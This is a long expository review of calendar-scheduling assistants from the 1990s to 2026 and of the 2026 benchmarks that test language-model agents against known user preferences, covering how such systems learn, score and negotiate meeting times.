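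It is therefore sensible to trust light weeks more than full ones, although the study compared people with different workloads rather than following the same person through light and full weeks. Light weeks can also be unusual, for example because half the team is on holiday. If the agent knows when each meeting was booked, it can instead give more weight to meetings the user arranged while most of the week was still open. The last bookings in a full week are weak evidence of her preferences, because she had few free hours left to choose from.

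### Gaps need more than a score for each slot

Preferences about gaps between meetings raise a different problem, because counting bookings by hour doesn't show how meetings are spaced. Suppose one user meets at 10:00 and 11:00 on Monday and at 14:00 and 15:00 on Tuesday. Another meets at 10:00 and 14:00 on Monday and at 11:00 and 15:00 on Tuesday. Both use each hour once, so they get identical scores, but the first user's meetings are back to back and the second user's are spread out.

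A simple correction is to score the whole day as

V = (sum of v(t) over the booked slots) + g × (number of back-to-back pairs),

where g is positive for someone who likes meetings together and negative for someone who wants gaps. Suppose a user already has a meeting at 10:00, and the agent must add one at 11:00, worth 0.70 by itself, or at 14:00, worth 0.65. With g = −0.15, the 11:00 slot adds only 0.55, so an agent that ignores gaps books it and causes a regret of 0.10. With g = 0.15, the same booking is right. An agent allowed to rearrange the calendar could do this repeatedly, as it could with any attribute that its value function omits.

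The agent could estimate g from past choices, but full days would again help little, because nearly every free slot on them is next to a meeting. A single number would also be too simple for the 10.3% who wanted blocks with breaks between them. They may welcome a second meeting in a row and dislike a fourth, so the score would have to depend on the length of each run. Asking "How many meetings in a row are too many?" would reveal that limit much sooner than past choices would.

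### Later studies and the missing measure of satisfaction

Sun and colleagues studied a single employer with headquarters on the US West Coast and did not ask whether people were satisfied with the meetings they attended. Someone who prefers mornings may still be content with a useful meeting at 15:00. No later study seems to have compared stated meeting hours with the same people's calendars. *Identifying Factors Contributing to Bad Days for Software Developers* (2024) came close, since 131 of its 214 respondents agreed to let researchers analyse work records that included meeting hours, but the analysis focused on code reviews and build times.

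The closest later study of this kind is *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling* (Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren, 2026), which surveyed 248 staff at two Swedish hospitals where employees help plan their own shifts. It also obtained 90 days of logged hours for 238 of them. Some staff preferred to compress their shifts to get longer stretches of leave, while others preferred to spread their leave out. Each additional point on the score for preferring compressed shifts was associated with 1.76 times the odds of working more than 40 hours in over a quarter of weeks (95% interval 1.19 to 2.60).

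The same preference had no statistically significant association with the other eight measures of working time, including single days off and runs of more than four shifts, where a wish to compress work should be especially easy to see. So even when people have a formal say in their schedules, a stated preference may show up in only some measures of the hours they work. Staff who reported more support and personal influence in scheduling were more satisfied with their working hours, but the preference for compressing shifts did not predict satisfaction.

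*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers about how they had divided their last working week among 16 activities and how they would ideally divide it. The average gap between actual and ideal time per activity was 4.73 percentage points among very satisfied developers and 10.37 among very dissatisfied ones. This suggests that mismatches matter to people, but the study had no logged hours to check the answers against, and a bad week could also make someone exaggerate the time they lost to unwelcome work. The survey covered how much time developers spent in meetings, but not when those meetings took place.

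Logged plans can also misrepresent what a user did, which matters when she blocks out time for herself. Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, followed 24,265 tasks entered by 957 new users of a planning app. Users marked 77.6% of timed tasks complete later than planned, typically by about an hour, and abandoned 32.0% of all tasks. They may have finished some tasks on time and ticked them off late. Still, an agent should treat a block labelled "write report, 9:00" as closer to a statement of what the user hopes to do than to a record of what she did, unless it can see that she kept to it.

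## Calendar assistants used at work, from the 1990s to 2026

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built calendar assistants that use information about a user's preferences to make suggestions or bookings. Most of these assistants learned the preferences from what users did, and some also had users state them. The researchers rarely had a good way to check whether the results were what users wanted.

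### Learning by watching the user

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Calendar Apprentice, one of the first learning assistants in routine use. From June 1991, a secretary used it to manage a faculty member's meetings. As she entered a meeting, the program suggested details such as its day, time, length and place, and she could accept each suggestion or type something else. Her final entry became a new training example. The program used these examples to build decision trees, which make predictions through a series of questions about the meeting. The project eventually drew on about five user-years of experience.

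The secretary could override the program's wrong suggestions with a few keystrokes, and they led to bad meetings only if she let them through. But an accepted suggestion is weaker evidence of a preference than an entry typed from scratch. Suppose a user wants an hour for 50% of her meetings, half an hour for 30%, and doesn't mind for the other 20%. If the program always suggests an hour and she accepts whenever she doesn't mind, 70% of her meetings will last an hour. If it always suggests half an hour, only 50% will. A program that learns from those meetings is learning partly from its own suggestions.

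*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) described a similar assistant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which predicted how its user would respond to an invitation. Each time she acted, it recorded what she did, along with 32 details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and her schedule for that day and week. For a new invitation, it found the five most similar situations and used them to predict what she would do, giving closer matches more weight.

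The agent also calculated its confidence in each prediction:

confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁)/(d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/5.

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest past situation in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is how many of the five situations were reasonably close and led to that action. The numbers d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for other actions. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose all five situations are reasonably close invitations, and the user accepted four, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined the fifth, at a distance of 4. The agent predicts with about 0.88 confidence that she will accept. If only two past invitations are reasonably close, one accepted at a distance of 2 and one declined at 4, its confidence is only 0.20.

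The user could set two thresholds on this number. The agent would show its prediction above the lower threshold and act without checking above the higher one. She could also let it act alone only on meetings that were some time away. But the formula does not ensure that an agent with a confidence of 0.88 is right 88% of the time. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a graph of past confidence and errors to help them choose sensible thresholds.

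When the agent was wrong, the user could tell it that it had given too much or too little importance to the organiser, the other participants or the topic. This small stated correction to an inferred model supplies a reason that the user's action alone would not reveal.

Kozierok and Maes tested the agents on several months of simulated meetings for a professor, her director and six students. They based most of the characters on real people, gave each one a schedule and preferred meeting times, and wrote responses to match. The agents made far fewer errors over time, and their confidence in correct predictions began to rise. They also twice chose a group meeting time that every simulated person could accept. These results are encouraging evidence that the method can learn a consistent pattern, but weaker evidence about real users, whose responses depend on moods, pressure and facts that no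 program has stored.

To choose a time for a group, each agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation at every candidate hour and used the prediction as that hour's score. This treats predicted behaviour as a value function, but the times a user would accept can differ from the times she prefers. If she accepts anything her manager proposes, the agent would give all those hours similar scores, even if she dreads some of them.

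### Acting on learned decisions

In 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe described Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for its own meetings. Each person had an agent that could, among other things, reschedule meetings. At first, the agents learned from their users' past decisions when to act alone and when to leave the choice to the user. Some of the resulting errors were serious, and one agent wrongly cancelled a meeting.

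A learner that only tries to match past decisions treats all mismatches alike, so it can match most decisions and still take a few very bad actions. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user wants a meeting delayed by 15 minutes. If a correct delay gains 0.03 in value and a wrong one loses 0.05, delaying the meeting gains about 0.026 on average. Now suppose the agent is equally sure that she wants the meeting cancelled. If a correct cancellation also gains 0.03 but a wrong one loses 1.00, cancelling loses about 0.02 on average. Because the agent is equally confident in both cases, a single confidence threshold that allows the delay would also allow the cancellation.

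The Electric Elves researchers redesigned their agents to weigh the harm an error could do against the disruption of making everyone wait for the user's answer. An agent could now ask its user, delay the meeting to allow time for a reply, and later decide for itself if none came. The agents made better use of uncertain knowledge, even if that knowledge was not necessarily more accurate. This is probably the project's most useful lesson, since even a good model of a user will sometimes be wrong about an important meeting.

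### What a correct prediction means

Early assistants learned from few people. The Calendar Apprentice data that later researchers used covered about 2,000 events from two users. In *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) used 593,207 events that the company Konolabs had collected from 859 Google Calendar users over three years. They trained a neural network called NESA to predict each event's starting hour.

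NESA used the event's title and length, the user's identity, and the events already in that week's calendar. It processed titles both as words and as strings of letters, which helped with misspellings and abbreviations such as "Mtg". It gave a probability to each of the week's 168 hours. Kim and colleagues also tested NESA on 1,354 events with two or more attendees by adding up the attendees' probabilities for each hour. Most of these attendees were not in the training data.

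The table shows how often each method ranked the recorded hour first or in its top five. The random forest is a stronger version of Calendar Apprentice's method, with a thousand decision trees instead of one. The figures for guessing assume that all 168 hours are equally likely.

| Method | Personal events, first choice | Personal events, top five | Group events, first choice | Group events, top five |
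|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 14.8% | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Simple neural network | 4.4% | 18.0% | 4.1% | 19.3% |
| NESA | 6.0% | 21.6% | 9.6% | 27.4% |

NESA predicted the exact hour of a personal event about 6% of the time, which is about ten times the rate expected from guessing. The test counted a prediction as wrong even if it was only an hour off. Many events also have times that nobody could infer from a calendar, such as a dentist appointment booked for the only hour available.

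Kim and colleagues removed parts of the network to see which information mattered. The average of their four accuracy measures fell by 23.9% without the events already in the week, but by only 4.7% without the user's identity. Those events also contain information about the user's habits, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that individual preferences hardly matter. Still, much of what NESA learned may have been which hours were still empty and when people generally have lunch.

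The larger problem is that NESA's test counts the recorded hour as correct even if the user would have preferred another. In the earlier example of 80 meetings, an agent that always predicts 15:00 matches 75% of the user's bookings, while one that always suggests 10:00, her favourite hour, matches only 25%. Predicting old bookings more accurately would clearly improve an agent meant to fill in a calendar as its user would, but an agent meant to find her the best available slot could end up copying her colleagues' habits more closely.

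### PTIME: asking first and learning later

PTIME, short for Personalized Time Management, was the most thorough attempt to combine stated and inferred preferences in a calendar assistant. The research institute SRI International developed it as part of CALO, a large project on learning assistants funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, an early paper by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, describes a plan for PTIME to learn users' time preferences by watching them. Users could also give it direct advice, such as not to book meetings just before lunch, and would trust it with more decisions as its suggestions improved.

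The early version scored schedules with a weighted sum of features such as the day and the start time. This worked well enough when several suitable times were free, but badly when no time met the whole request, because the user then had to give something up. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Alice, who wants 90 minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon when no such slot exists. She might accept 60 minutes that afternoon, or prefer the full 90 minutes in the morning.

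To find out what matters in such cases, the team interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI, who also recorded their schedules and meeting requests for a week. The relative importance of different factors varied considerably from person to person. The team settled on seven criteria:

- the time window of the new meeting
- its length
- conflicts with other meetings
- its location
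- who attends
- changes to existing meetings
- the preferences of the other people affected

PTIME's designers left out two other criteria: how much a new schedule disrupts the old one overall, and how well it accommodates meetings that run late. Both depend on the whole schedule, so including them would have made the search for good options too hard. Interviewees had also mentioned how fragmented and how dense their calendars were. PTIME's value function therefore omitted things that its designers knew some users cared about, and more data from those users could not have added them.

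New users saw a series of optional panels about their general preferences. On one, they sorted the seven criteria into four groups. PTIME used a criterion's group to set its importance, and the relative positions of criteria to set how pairs interact. This was quick, but the positions of two criteria on a panel are weak evidence of whether a good time can make up for a short meeting. If a user's answers contradicted each other, the program dropped or loosened some of them without asking her, because the designers thought that asking would only add confusion.

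### How the Choquet integral lets criteria interact

PTIME combined the criteria with a formula called the Choquet integral. In the version that considers single criteria and pairs, the score of a schedule is

F = (sum of aᵢzᵢ over all criteria) + (sum of aᵢⱼ × min(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs).

Each zᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the schedule satisfies criterion i, and aᵢ is that criterion's importance. The number aᵢⱼ is positive if criteria i and j complement each other, so that the user wants both satisfied, and negative if one can largely replace the other. If every aᵢⱼ is zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

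Suppose that only time and length matter to Alice, and that she has three options. The figures are invented.

| Option | Time | Length | Equal weights | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes in the morning | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 60 minutes in the afternoon | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 75 minutes around noon | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

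The column for complements uses an importance of 0.3 for each criterion and an interaction of 0.4. The noon meeting scores 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.65, and the morning meeting scores 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58, so Alice prefers the noon meeting, which is the compromise. The column for substitutes uses an importance of 0.7 for each criterion and an interaction of −0.4, so she prefers the morning meeting, which fully satisfies one criterion.

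An agent that uses a weighted sum would never offer Alice the noon compromise as its best option, whatever its weights and however many of her choices it had seen. If the two weights add up to 1, the scores of the other two options always add up to 1.40, so at least one of them scores 0.70 or more.

This extra flexibility makes the model harder to learn. A full Choquet integral over seven criteria would need up to 128 coefficients, so the team modeled interactions only between pairs of criteria, as a compromise between describing users well and having enough evidence about each user.

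### Learning from the options users picked

After each request, PTIME offered a list of possible schedules, typically ten (Yorke-Smith 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*). The list mixed high-scoring options with deliberately different ones, in case its model of the user was wrong. When the user picked one, PTIME adjusted its coefficients so that similar options would rank above those she had passed over.

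A user's choice among the schedules PTIME displayed is much better evidence than an old booking, because PTIME had a record of the options it had shown. If the user compares all ten schedules, her click shows that she prefers one to the other nine. But if she reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable schedule, picking the third shows only that she rejected the first two. Counting that click as a preference over the other seven would add false evidence, and PTIME would partly learn the order in which it had listed the options.

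PTIME took a weighted average of the stated and learned coefficients, and the weight on the stated ones, α, declined as the user kept using the system. If a user's answers implied an importance of 0.60 for length and her choices implied 0.20, PTIME would use 0.52 at α = 0.8 and 0.28 at α = 0.2. Reducing α makes sense if choices become more reliable as they accumulate, but PTIME reduced it whether or not the learned coefficients were closer to what the user wanted. If she took the first acceptable option because she was in a hurry, PTIME would gradually give those choices more weight than the preferences she had stated.

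### What PTIME's evaluators could measure

Berry and colleagues report that the learning method found the right preferences in artificial tests with consistent feedback. Real users' stated preferences correlated only weakly with their "true" ones, which the team could measure only approximately. The learned ranking of schedules was also inexact, but PTIME became good at suggesting the schedules users most preferred.

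Users were satisfied, and interviews suggested that the seven criteria were enough for typical office meetings. But the evaluation did not show that a model built from users' answers was better than one with random coefficients, or that the system learned real users' true preferences. It had few subjects and little data. An acceptable schedule was also usually among the first three listed, so learning could do little to improve the results.

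The random model may have done fairly well because PTIME's importance coefficients cannot be negative, so even random ones count every criterion in the right direction, as Dawes's random weights did. The search had also already accounted for the request, the calendars and the other participants. If the remaining options are all tolerable, a user may be content with a poor model of her preferences, so her satisfaction is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. A fully delegated decision would be a harder test, because PTIME would have to put the best schedule first without the user looking at the list.

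CALO's sponsors wanted proof that the assistants learned. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2017), an article by members of the PTIME team, describes how an independent evaluator tested whether they did. People worked with CALO for a week in a special location, with guidance on how many meetings to schedule. The evaluator then gave the system the same questions with and without what it had learned. For one question, it had to rank 7:00, 10:00, 10:30, 15:00 and 20:00 as times for a particular meeting. A human arbitrator, who could see the calendars and preferences and question the participants, decided the correct ranking for the whole group.

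The scoring made any benefit from learning hard to see. Ranking questions were scored as 2 × (τ + 1), where τ measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. A ranking unrelated to the correct one therefore earned 2 points out of 4. The evaluator asked three versions of each question that had two possible answers. A program that always gave the same answer had a 3/8 chance of getting exactly two of the three right. That earned 67%, which was above the target for the version that had learned.

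Even perfect scoring would have tested PTIME against the arbitrator's view of what suited everyone, which is a reasonable standard for a group's meeting but differs from how much one user wants each slot. Yorke-Smith writes that, in retrospect, the project gave too little attention to whether people found the system useful and easy to use. He also warns that judging one component by the performance of the whole system can mislead, as it could with PTIME, whose users were satisfied although its preference model was unproven. The team's later overview, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues' *PTIME* (2011), reports an evaluation of perceived usefulness, which affects whether people adopt an assistant but does not measure the regret from its bookings.

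### Calendar.help and the cases it left to people

Microsoft Research took a more practical approach with Calendar.help (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017). When subscribers joined, they stated a few default preferences, such as their usual meeting length, and gave the system access to their calendars. To schedule a meeting, they copied an assistant called Cal into an email and asked it to arrange one. Cal sent the invitees some times when the subscriber was free and booked one that suited them.

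Cal had no detailed value function over the subscriber's free time. It relied on her defaults and what she wrote in each request, and the invitee usually made the final choice from the times offered. This was harmless if the subscriber had no objection to any free hour. But if Cal offered 10:00 and 17:00 on behalf of the invented user in the five-slot example, she could end up with a meeting at 17:00 because the invitee preferred it.

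The system divided the work into small steps, such as finding the length of a meeting in an email. Software did the steps it could, and people without special training did the rest. Requests that didn't fit the standard procedure went to a scheduling expert. In a field study from April to August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of them led to a scheduled meeting.

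Experts had to help with 61% of the requests. The most common reasons were several or unexpected replies from an invitee, a set of proposed times that didn't suit everyone, and no reply at all. Requests that needed an expert took an average of 19.3 minutes of human work, and the rest took 2.6. Most of the difficulty therefore came from dealing with other people, and knowing the subscriber's preferences perfectly would have solved only part of it. The requests were also simpler than much office scheduling, since 84% were for meetings between two people.

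After the study, Cranshaw and colleagues tested how well software could take over more of the reading. On 994 requests, simple rules found the correct meeting length 62% of the time and the correct meeting time only 39% of the time. A separate program for interpreting invitees' replies was correct for 88% of the individual times offered, but it got every time right in only 73% of replies. Newer language models should do far better at this kind of reading. An agent's final booking is still a poor measure of its value function, because an agent that represents the user's preferences accurately can book the wrong time if it misreads a message.

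Users valued the time Cal saved, which one user estimated at three to five minutes per meeting. Its errors also affected people who had never signed up. One recruiter had to smooth things over with a job candidate who complained that Cal's reminders were pushy. Cal's makers responded by sending follow-up messages only during business hours. A value function that scores only time slots would not capture this problem, because pushy reminders can annoy an invitee even when the meeting is at an ideal hour.

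### General-purpose assistants

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer general-purpose assistants that can work with a user's calendar. In October 2025, Google added a feature to Gmail that suggests meeting times based on the user's calendar and the email she is answering. OpenAI's ChatGPT can store instructions and facts that a user asks it to remember, and since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on her past conversations. She can find and correct a stored instruction such as "no calls before ten", but if ChatGPT infers from several conversations that she dislikes mornings, she may not find out until a suggestion seems odd.

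An accuracy figure for a calendar assistant means little unless the maker explains whether the figure measures how well the assistant interprets requests, matches past bookings, or finds the slots users want.

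## Tests of language-model agents with known preferences

The makers of workplace assistants could rarely check a booking against what the user wanted. Researchers can do this when they invent the users and set their preferences. Three benchmarks from 2026 test calendar agents built on language models this way. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides the user's priorities and lets the agent infer them from past decisions. Microsoft Research's benchmark gives the agent an exact score for every slot. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the exact penalty for moving each item already in the calendar.

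| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it decides | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalConflictBench (Li and colleagues) | Past decisions and facts about the workplace | Which of several clashing events to accept | Share of wrong choices |
| SocialReasoning-Bench (Microsoft Research) | A score from 0 to 1 for every slot | Which time to settle on in a negotiation | Share of the available value secured |
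| CalBench (Zou and colleagues) | The cost of moving each item | Where to put a series of shared meetings | Cost above the cheapest schedule |

### Inferring hidden priorities

In CalConflictBench, the agent must accept exactly one of several overlapping events. To make the users realistic, Li and colleagues interviewed people from research labs and technology companies and studied anonymised calendars. For each role, such as a lab head or a software engineer, they then listed typical meetings, common reasons for clashes, and weighted priorities, such as keeping to deadlines or looking after junior staff.

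A program filled a year's calendar for each user with regular meetings and added events that clashed with them. If the user was supposed to keep the regular meeting, the program added less important events. If not, it added one event that was more important than the meeting and several that were less important. Two people checked each case independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They could change the answer marked as correct if it didn't fit the role's priorities.

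In one published example, a doctoral student has five events at about 14:30: a planning meeting, an equipment check, a session on a data-processing script, a reading group and a CV workshop. The correct choice is the equipment check, because faulty equipment could spoil his experiments.

The main test covers ten users in two invented organisations, with 104 decisions for each user over a simulated year. The agent sees the organisation chart and up to 20 of the user's past decisions, but never the user's priorities. The table gives error rates for five of the models when five events clash. Choosing at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

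| Model | First decision | First 25 decisions | All 104 decisions | Fall in errors, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 39% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 36% | 38% | 35% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 40% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 46% | 45% | −3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66% | 66% | 65% | −3% |

GPT-5 did far better than chance, but it had most of that advantage before it had seen any of the user's decisions. This suggests that the models relied mainly on general knowledge about jobs and meetings, although the figures for the first decision are noisy because there were only ten users. The test favours such knowledge because the priorities come from the user's role. A model that knows what lab heads usually care about can often guess what a particular lab head will do, so the test provides little evidence about whether it could distinguish two lab heads with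 different tastes.

When GPT-5 chose wrongly, it often ranked the correct event third or lower. Li and colleagues also asked for a ranking of the five events and scored it from 1, if the correct event came first, to 0, if it came last. GPT-5 averaged 0.83, which puts the correct event 0.68 places below the top. Assuming that GPT-5 always accepted the event it ranked first, the correct event was on average about 1.9 places below the top when it chose wrongly. Ordering the other four events at random would give an average of 2.5. The benchmark assigns no values to the events, so nobody can calculate the regret these errors caused.

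Increasing the history given to Qwen3-8B from one past decision to 20 changed the results slightly and inconsistently, and sometimes made them worse. The error rate was 39% when the prompt told a model to reason explicitly, and 40% when it told the model to restate the past decisions before reasoning.

These results are poor given that the history was much better evidence than a real calendar. It listed the events the user had declined as well as the one she had accepted, and her decisions followed her priorities rather than pressure from a manager to accept a bad hour or a wish to avoid an awkward refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions also depend on things that calendars don't record, such as tiredness or an unexpected task.

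In one case, a model misjudged a user without misreading her history. The user had a doctor's appointment at the same time as a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 correctly chose the appointment. Qwen3-32B chose the meeting, reasoning that people can usually reschedule a standard medical visit. That may be true for some people, and a real engineer on call might well agree. If the user had told her agent "never move my medical appointments", it would not have had to infer which she preferred.

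Li and colleagues report no run in which they told the agent the user's priorities. The prompt mentions "principles" provided for each event, but the published example input contains none. The results therefore don't show how many errors came from failing to infer the priorities and how many from failing to apply them. If GPT-5 still chose wrongly 20% of the time when told the priorities, poor inference would account for only 15 percentage points of its 35% error rate.

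### A written memory of inferred priorities

The PEARL method lets the agent write down what it has inferred. The agent starts with an empty list and can store up to ten notes of at most 350 characters each, such as "Equipment checks come before routine meetings." At each clash, it can read and rewrite the notes before choosing an event. The notes carry over to the next clash, so the agent doesn't have to work out the same priority again from a long history.

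Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use these notes through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The model earned rewards for giving a valid answer, choosing the correct event, ranking that event near the top, and using the notes. At decision t in a run of N decisions, the weights on the last two rewards were

ranking: 0.5 × t/N
using the notes: 0.5 × (1 − t/N).

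The model gained more from recording priorities early in a run and more from ranking events well later on. Training compared attempts only with others at the same point in a run, because choosing well is harder before the user has revealed much.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Errors over 104 decisions | Fall in errors, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | −3% |
| Untrained, with notes | 41% | 5% |
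| Trained on correct answers, without notes | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% |

If PEARL's errors fell steadily over the year, they would have gone from about 19% in the first quarter to about 5% in the last. This is strong evidence that training can make a model use a history it would otherwise leave unused, while a notebook alone did little.

It is less clear how much the trained model learned about each user. Training on correct answers, without notes, accounted for 18 of the 33 points of improvement, and some of that gain probably came from learning the rules for each role. Li and colleagues built the training data from four invented organisations with ten users each, and they do not state whether the test users were among them. Even if the test users were new, a model that had seen many lab heads in training would already know what the benchmark's lab heads prefer, since they differ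 less from one another than real colleagues with the same job title do.

The reward for using the notes also did not depend on whether they were true. Li and colleagues measured the agent's decisions, but not how well its notes matched the hidden priorities. A user who read "prefers client calls to team meetings" in the notes could correct it if it were wrong, which would be an advantage over a value function hidden inside a neural network. But if the model learned to choose well partly without relying on its notes, editing a note might not change what the model does.

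### Exact scores and weak negotiation

SocialReasoning-Bench gives the agent the user's score for every slot, so the agent does not have to infer preferences. The software generates one-hour events between 8:00 and 19:00 on a single day. Each user prefers either mornings or afternoons, and this preference is converted into scores from 0 to 1, but Microsoft's documentation does not give the formula. In Sun and colleagues' survey, only about a third of respondents wanted all their meetings in the morning or all of them in the afternoon, so these users have simpler preferences than most employees. This matters little because the benchmark tests how well an agent negotiates with scores it already has.

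Each meeting request comes from one of seven kinds of people, ranging from a stranger to the user's manager. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and they differ in value to the user. The requester's agent always first proposes a time that conflicts with the user's calendar, so accepting the first proposal is always a mistake. The two agents then have at most ten rounds to agree.

The outcome score introduced earlier, which Microsoft Research calls outcome optimality, is 1 for the user's best slot among those free on both calendars and 0 for the worst. The requester's values are the inverse of the user's, so both sides could not score 1 even if both negotiated perfectly, and a score of 0.5 might be a fair compromise between colleagues. Microsoft Research acknowledges that the score treats all requesters alike, although pushing a senior executive too hard could damage a valuable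 relationship.

A second measure, due diligence, describes how the agent reached the outcome. It is the share of steps at which the agent acted as a simple reference procedure would have, such as by checking the calendar before answering, proposing the user's best slot first, and accepting a worse slot only after the requester had refused better ones.

Microsoft Research tested four models with two prompts. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools. The defensive prompt also told the agent to consult every source of information and to press for the best outcome for the user. All the models booked a meeting in nearly every task, but their average outcome optimality in the calendar tasks was below 0.5. The last column of the table gives the share of calendar tasks that Microsoft Research classed as "robust", meaning that outcome optimality and due diligence were both at least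 0.5.

| Model | Gain in average outcome from the defensive prompt | Robust tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Almost none | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | Over 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Between those two | Over 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Between those two | 90% |

The robust shares look much better than the averages, but a robust task may still lose half of the available value. If 90% of a model's tasks score at least 0.5, its average must be at least 0.45, so Gemini 3 Flash could average below 0.5 only if nearly all its good outcomes were close to the threshold. Alternatively, the two sets of figures may come from different prompts, since Microsoft Research does not state which prompt produced the robust shares.

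In the published examples, agents with perfect information still lost value. In one, GPT-4.1 proposed the user's best slot first but gave in early and accepted a poor one. In another, it accepted the first proposal without checking and double-booked the user. Every agent had the correct value function, so errors in that function can't have caused these losses.

A wrong value function can cause losses just as large without any negotiation. In the five-slot example, the inferred values lead an agent to book 15:00 when all the slots are free. The outcome optimality of that choice is

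(0.75 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 0.81.

If 10:00 is taken, the stated values lead it to book 9:00, and the score is

(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) ≈ 0.46.

An agent with the stated values could therefore book 9:00, the best free slot by its own scores, and still leave the user with less than half of the available value. It would not detect the error, because it would score the result as a perfect 1. Better negotiation would make the outcome worse if the requester offered 15:00, which is actually the best remaining slot for the user. A weak negotiator would accept that offer, while a stronger one would hold out for 9:00.

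### Costs the agent knows but may not use well

In CalBench, five agents each manage one person's private calendar of 16 slots, and they have to agree on when to schedule meetings. Five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the five people. Errands initially fill 60% to 100% of each calendar, so a new meeting often displaces something, and some errands cannot be moved.

The agents first exchange messages about possible times. Each participant's agent then writes the meeting into its own calendar separately, moving other items if necessary. The meeting counts as scheduled only if all three agents choose the same slot and earlier meetings still match across everyone's calendars.

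The agent has a penalty for moving each item, which works like a value function for disruption. The penalties don't rank free slots, so an agent would treat 10:00 and 17:00 as equally good if both were empty. In half of the 90 tasks, every move has a penalty of 1. In the other half, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3 for moving an errand, and 1 per participant for moving an earlier meeting.

A solver with access to all the calendars calculates the schedule with the lowest cost. An agent's excess cost is the amount by which its user's cost exceeds her cost in that schedule, counting only the meetings that the agents managed to arrange. If her cost is lower, the excess is zero. The table shows the average excess cost per task, with three meetings per agent in each task.

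| Model | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Excess cost, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, varied costs | Excess cost, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 0.26 | 84.2% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 0.44 | 81.7% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 0.25 | 78.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 0.40 | 76.8% | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.44 | 77.0% | 0.24 |
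| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 0.40 | 79.3% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 0.18 | 84.4% | 0.38 |

When all moves cost the same, an agent only needs to move as few things as possible, and the models differ little. They differ more when some errands matter more than others. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. The models worked in mixed teams, so an agent's result also depends on its teammates. In addition, a meeting that the team fails to schedule adds no cost, and Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest excess cost in the varied tasks, left 23% of its meetings unscheduled.

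GPT-5.4 Mini's high cost seems to come partly from how rarely it told the other agents about its constraints. Zou and colleagues found that its messages mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, although it proposed slots and reported availability about as often as they did. Without information about its costs, the other agents could not tell which slots were worst for its user. To protect privacy, the instructions forbid agents to share their exact costs and let them describe only in words how difficult a move would be. The other agents must then guess how large a cost is from a phrase such as "that would be hard for us". Users face much the same problem when they describe their preferences to their own agents.

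Zou and colleagues also ran simple scheduling procedures without language models. In one, every participant sends the organiser a full list of costs, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest cost. This procedure scheduled every meeting, with an excess cost of 0.32 in the varied tasks. In another, participants only say whether a proposed slot is possible. It scheduled 63% of the meetings, with an excess cost of 3.64. The procedures also differ in other ways, including whether they move earlier meetings, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much cost information helps. The results still suggest that organisers schedule much better when they know how much participants mind a slot than when they only know whether participants are available.

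A footnote in Zou and colleagues' paper contains the result most relevant to value functions. In pilot runs, they showed the models costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the models often treated them as nearly equal. For the main experiment, they displayed the same costs as 1, 10 and 100, then converted them back for scoring. They give no figures for the pilot, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it indicates that a language model can have correct numbers and still fail to give them the intended weight. Such a model might treat a user's slots at 0.60 and 0.75 as equally acceptable, even if she cares a good deal about the difference.

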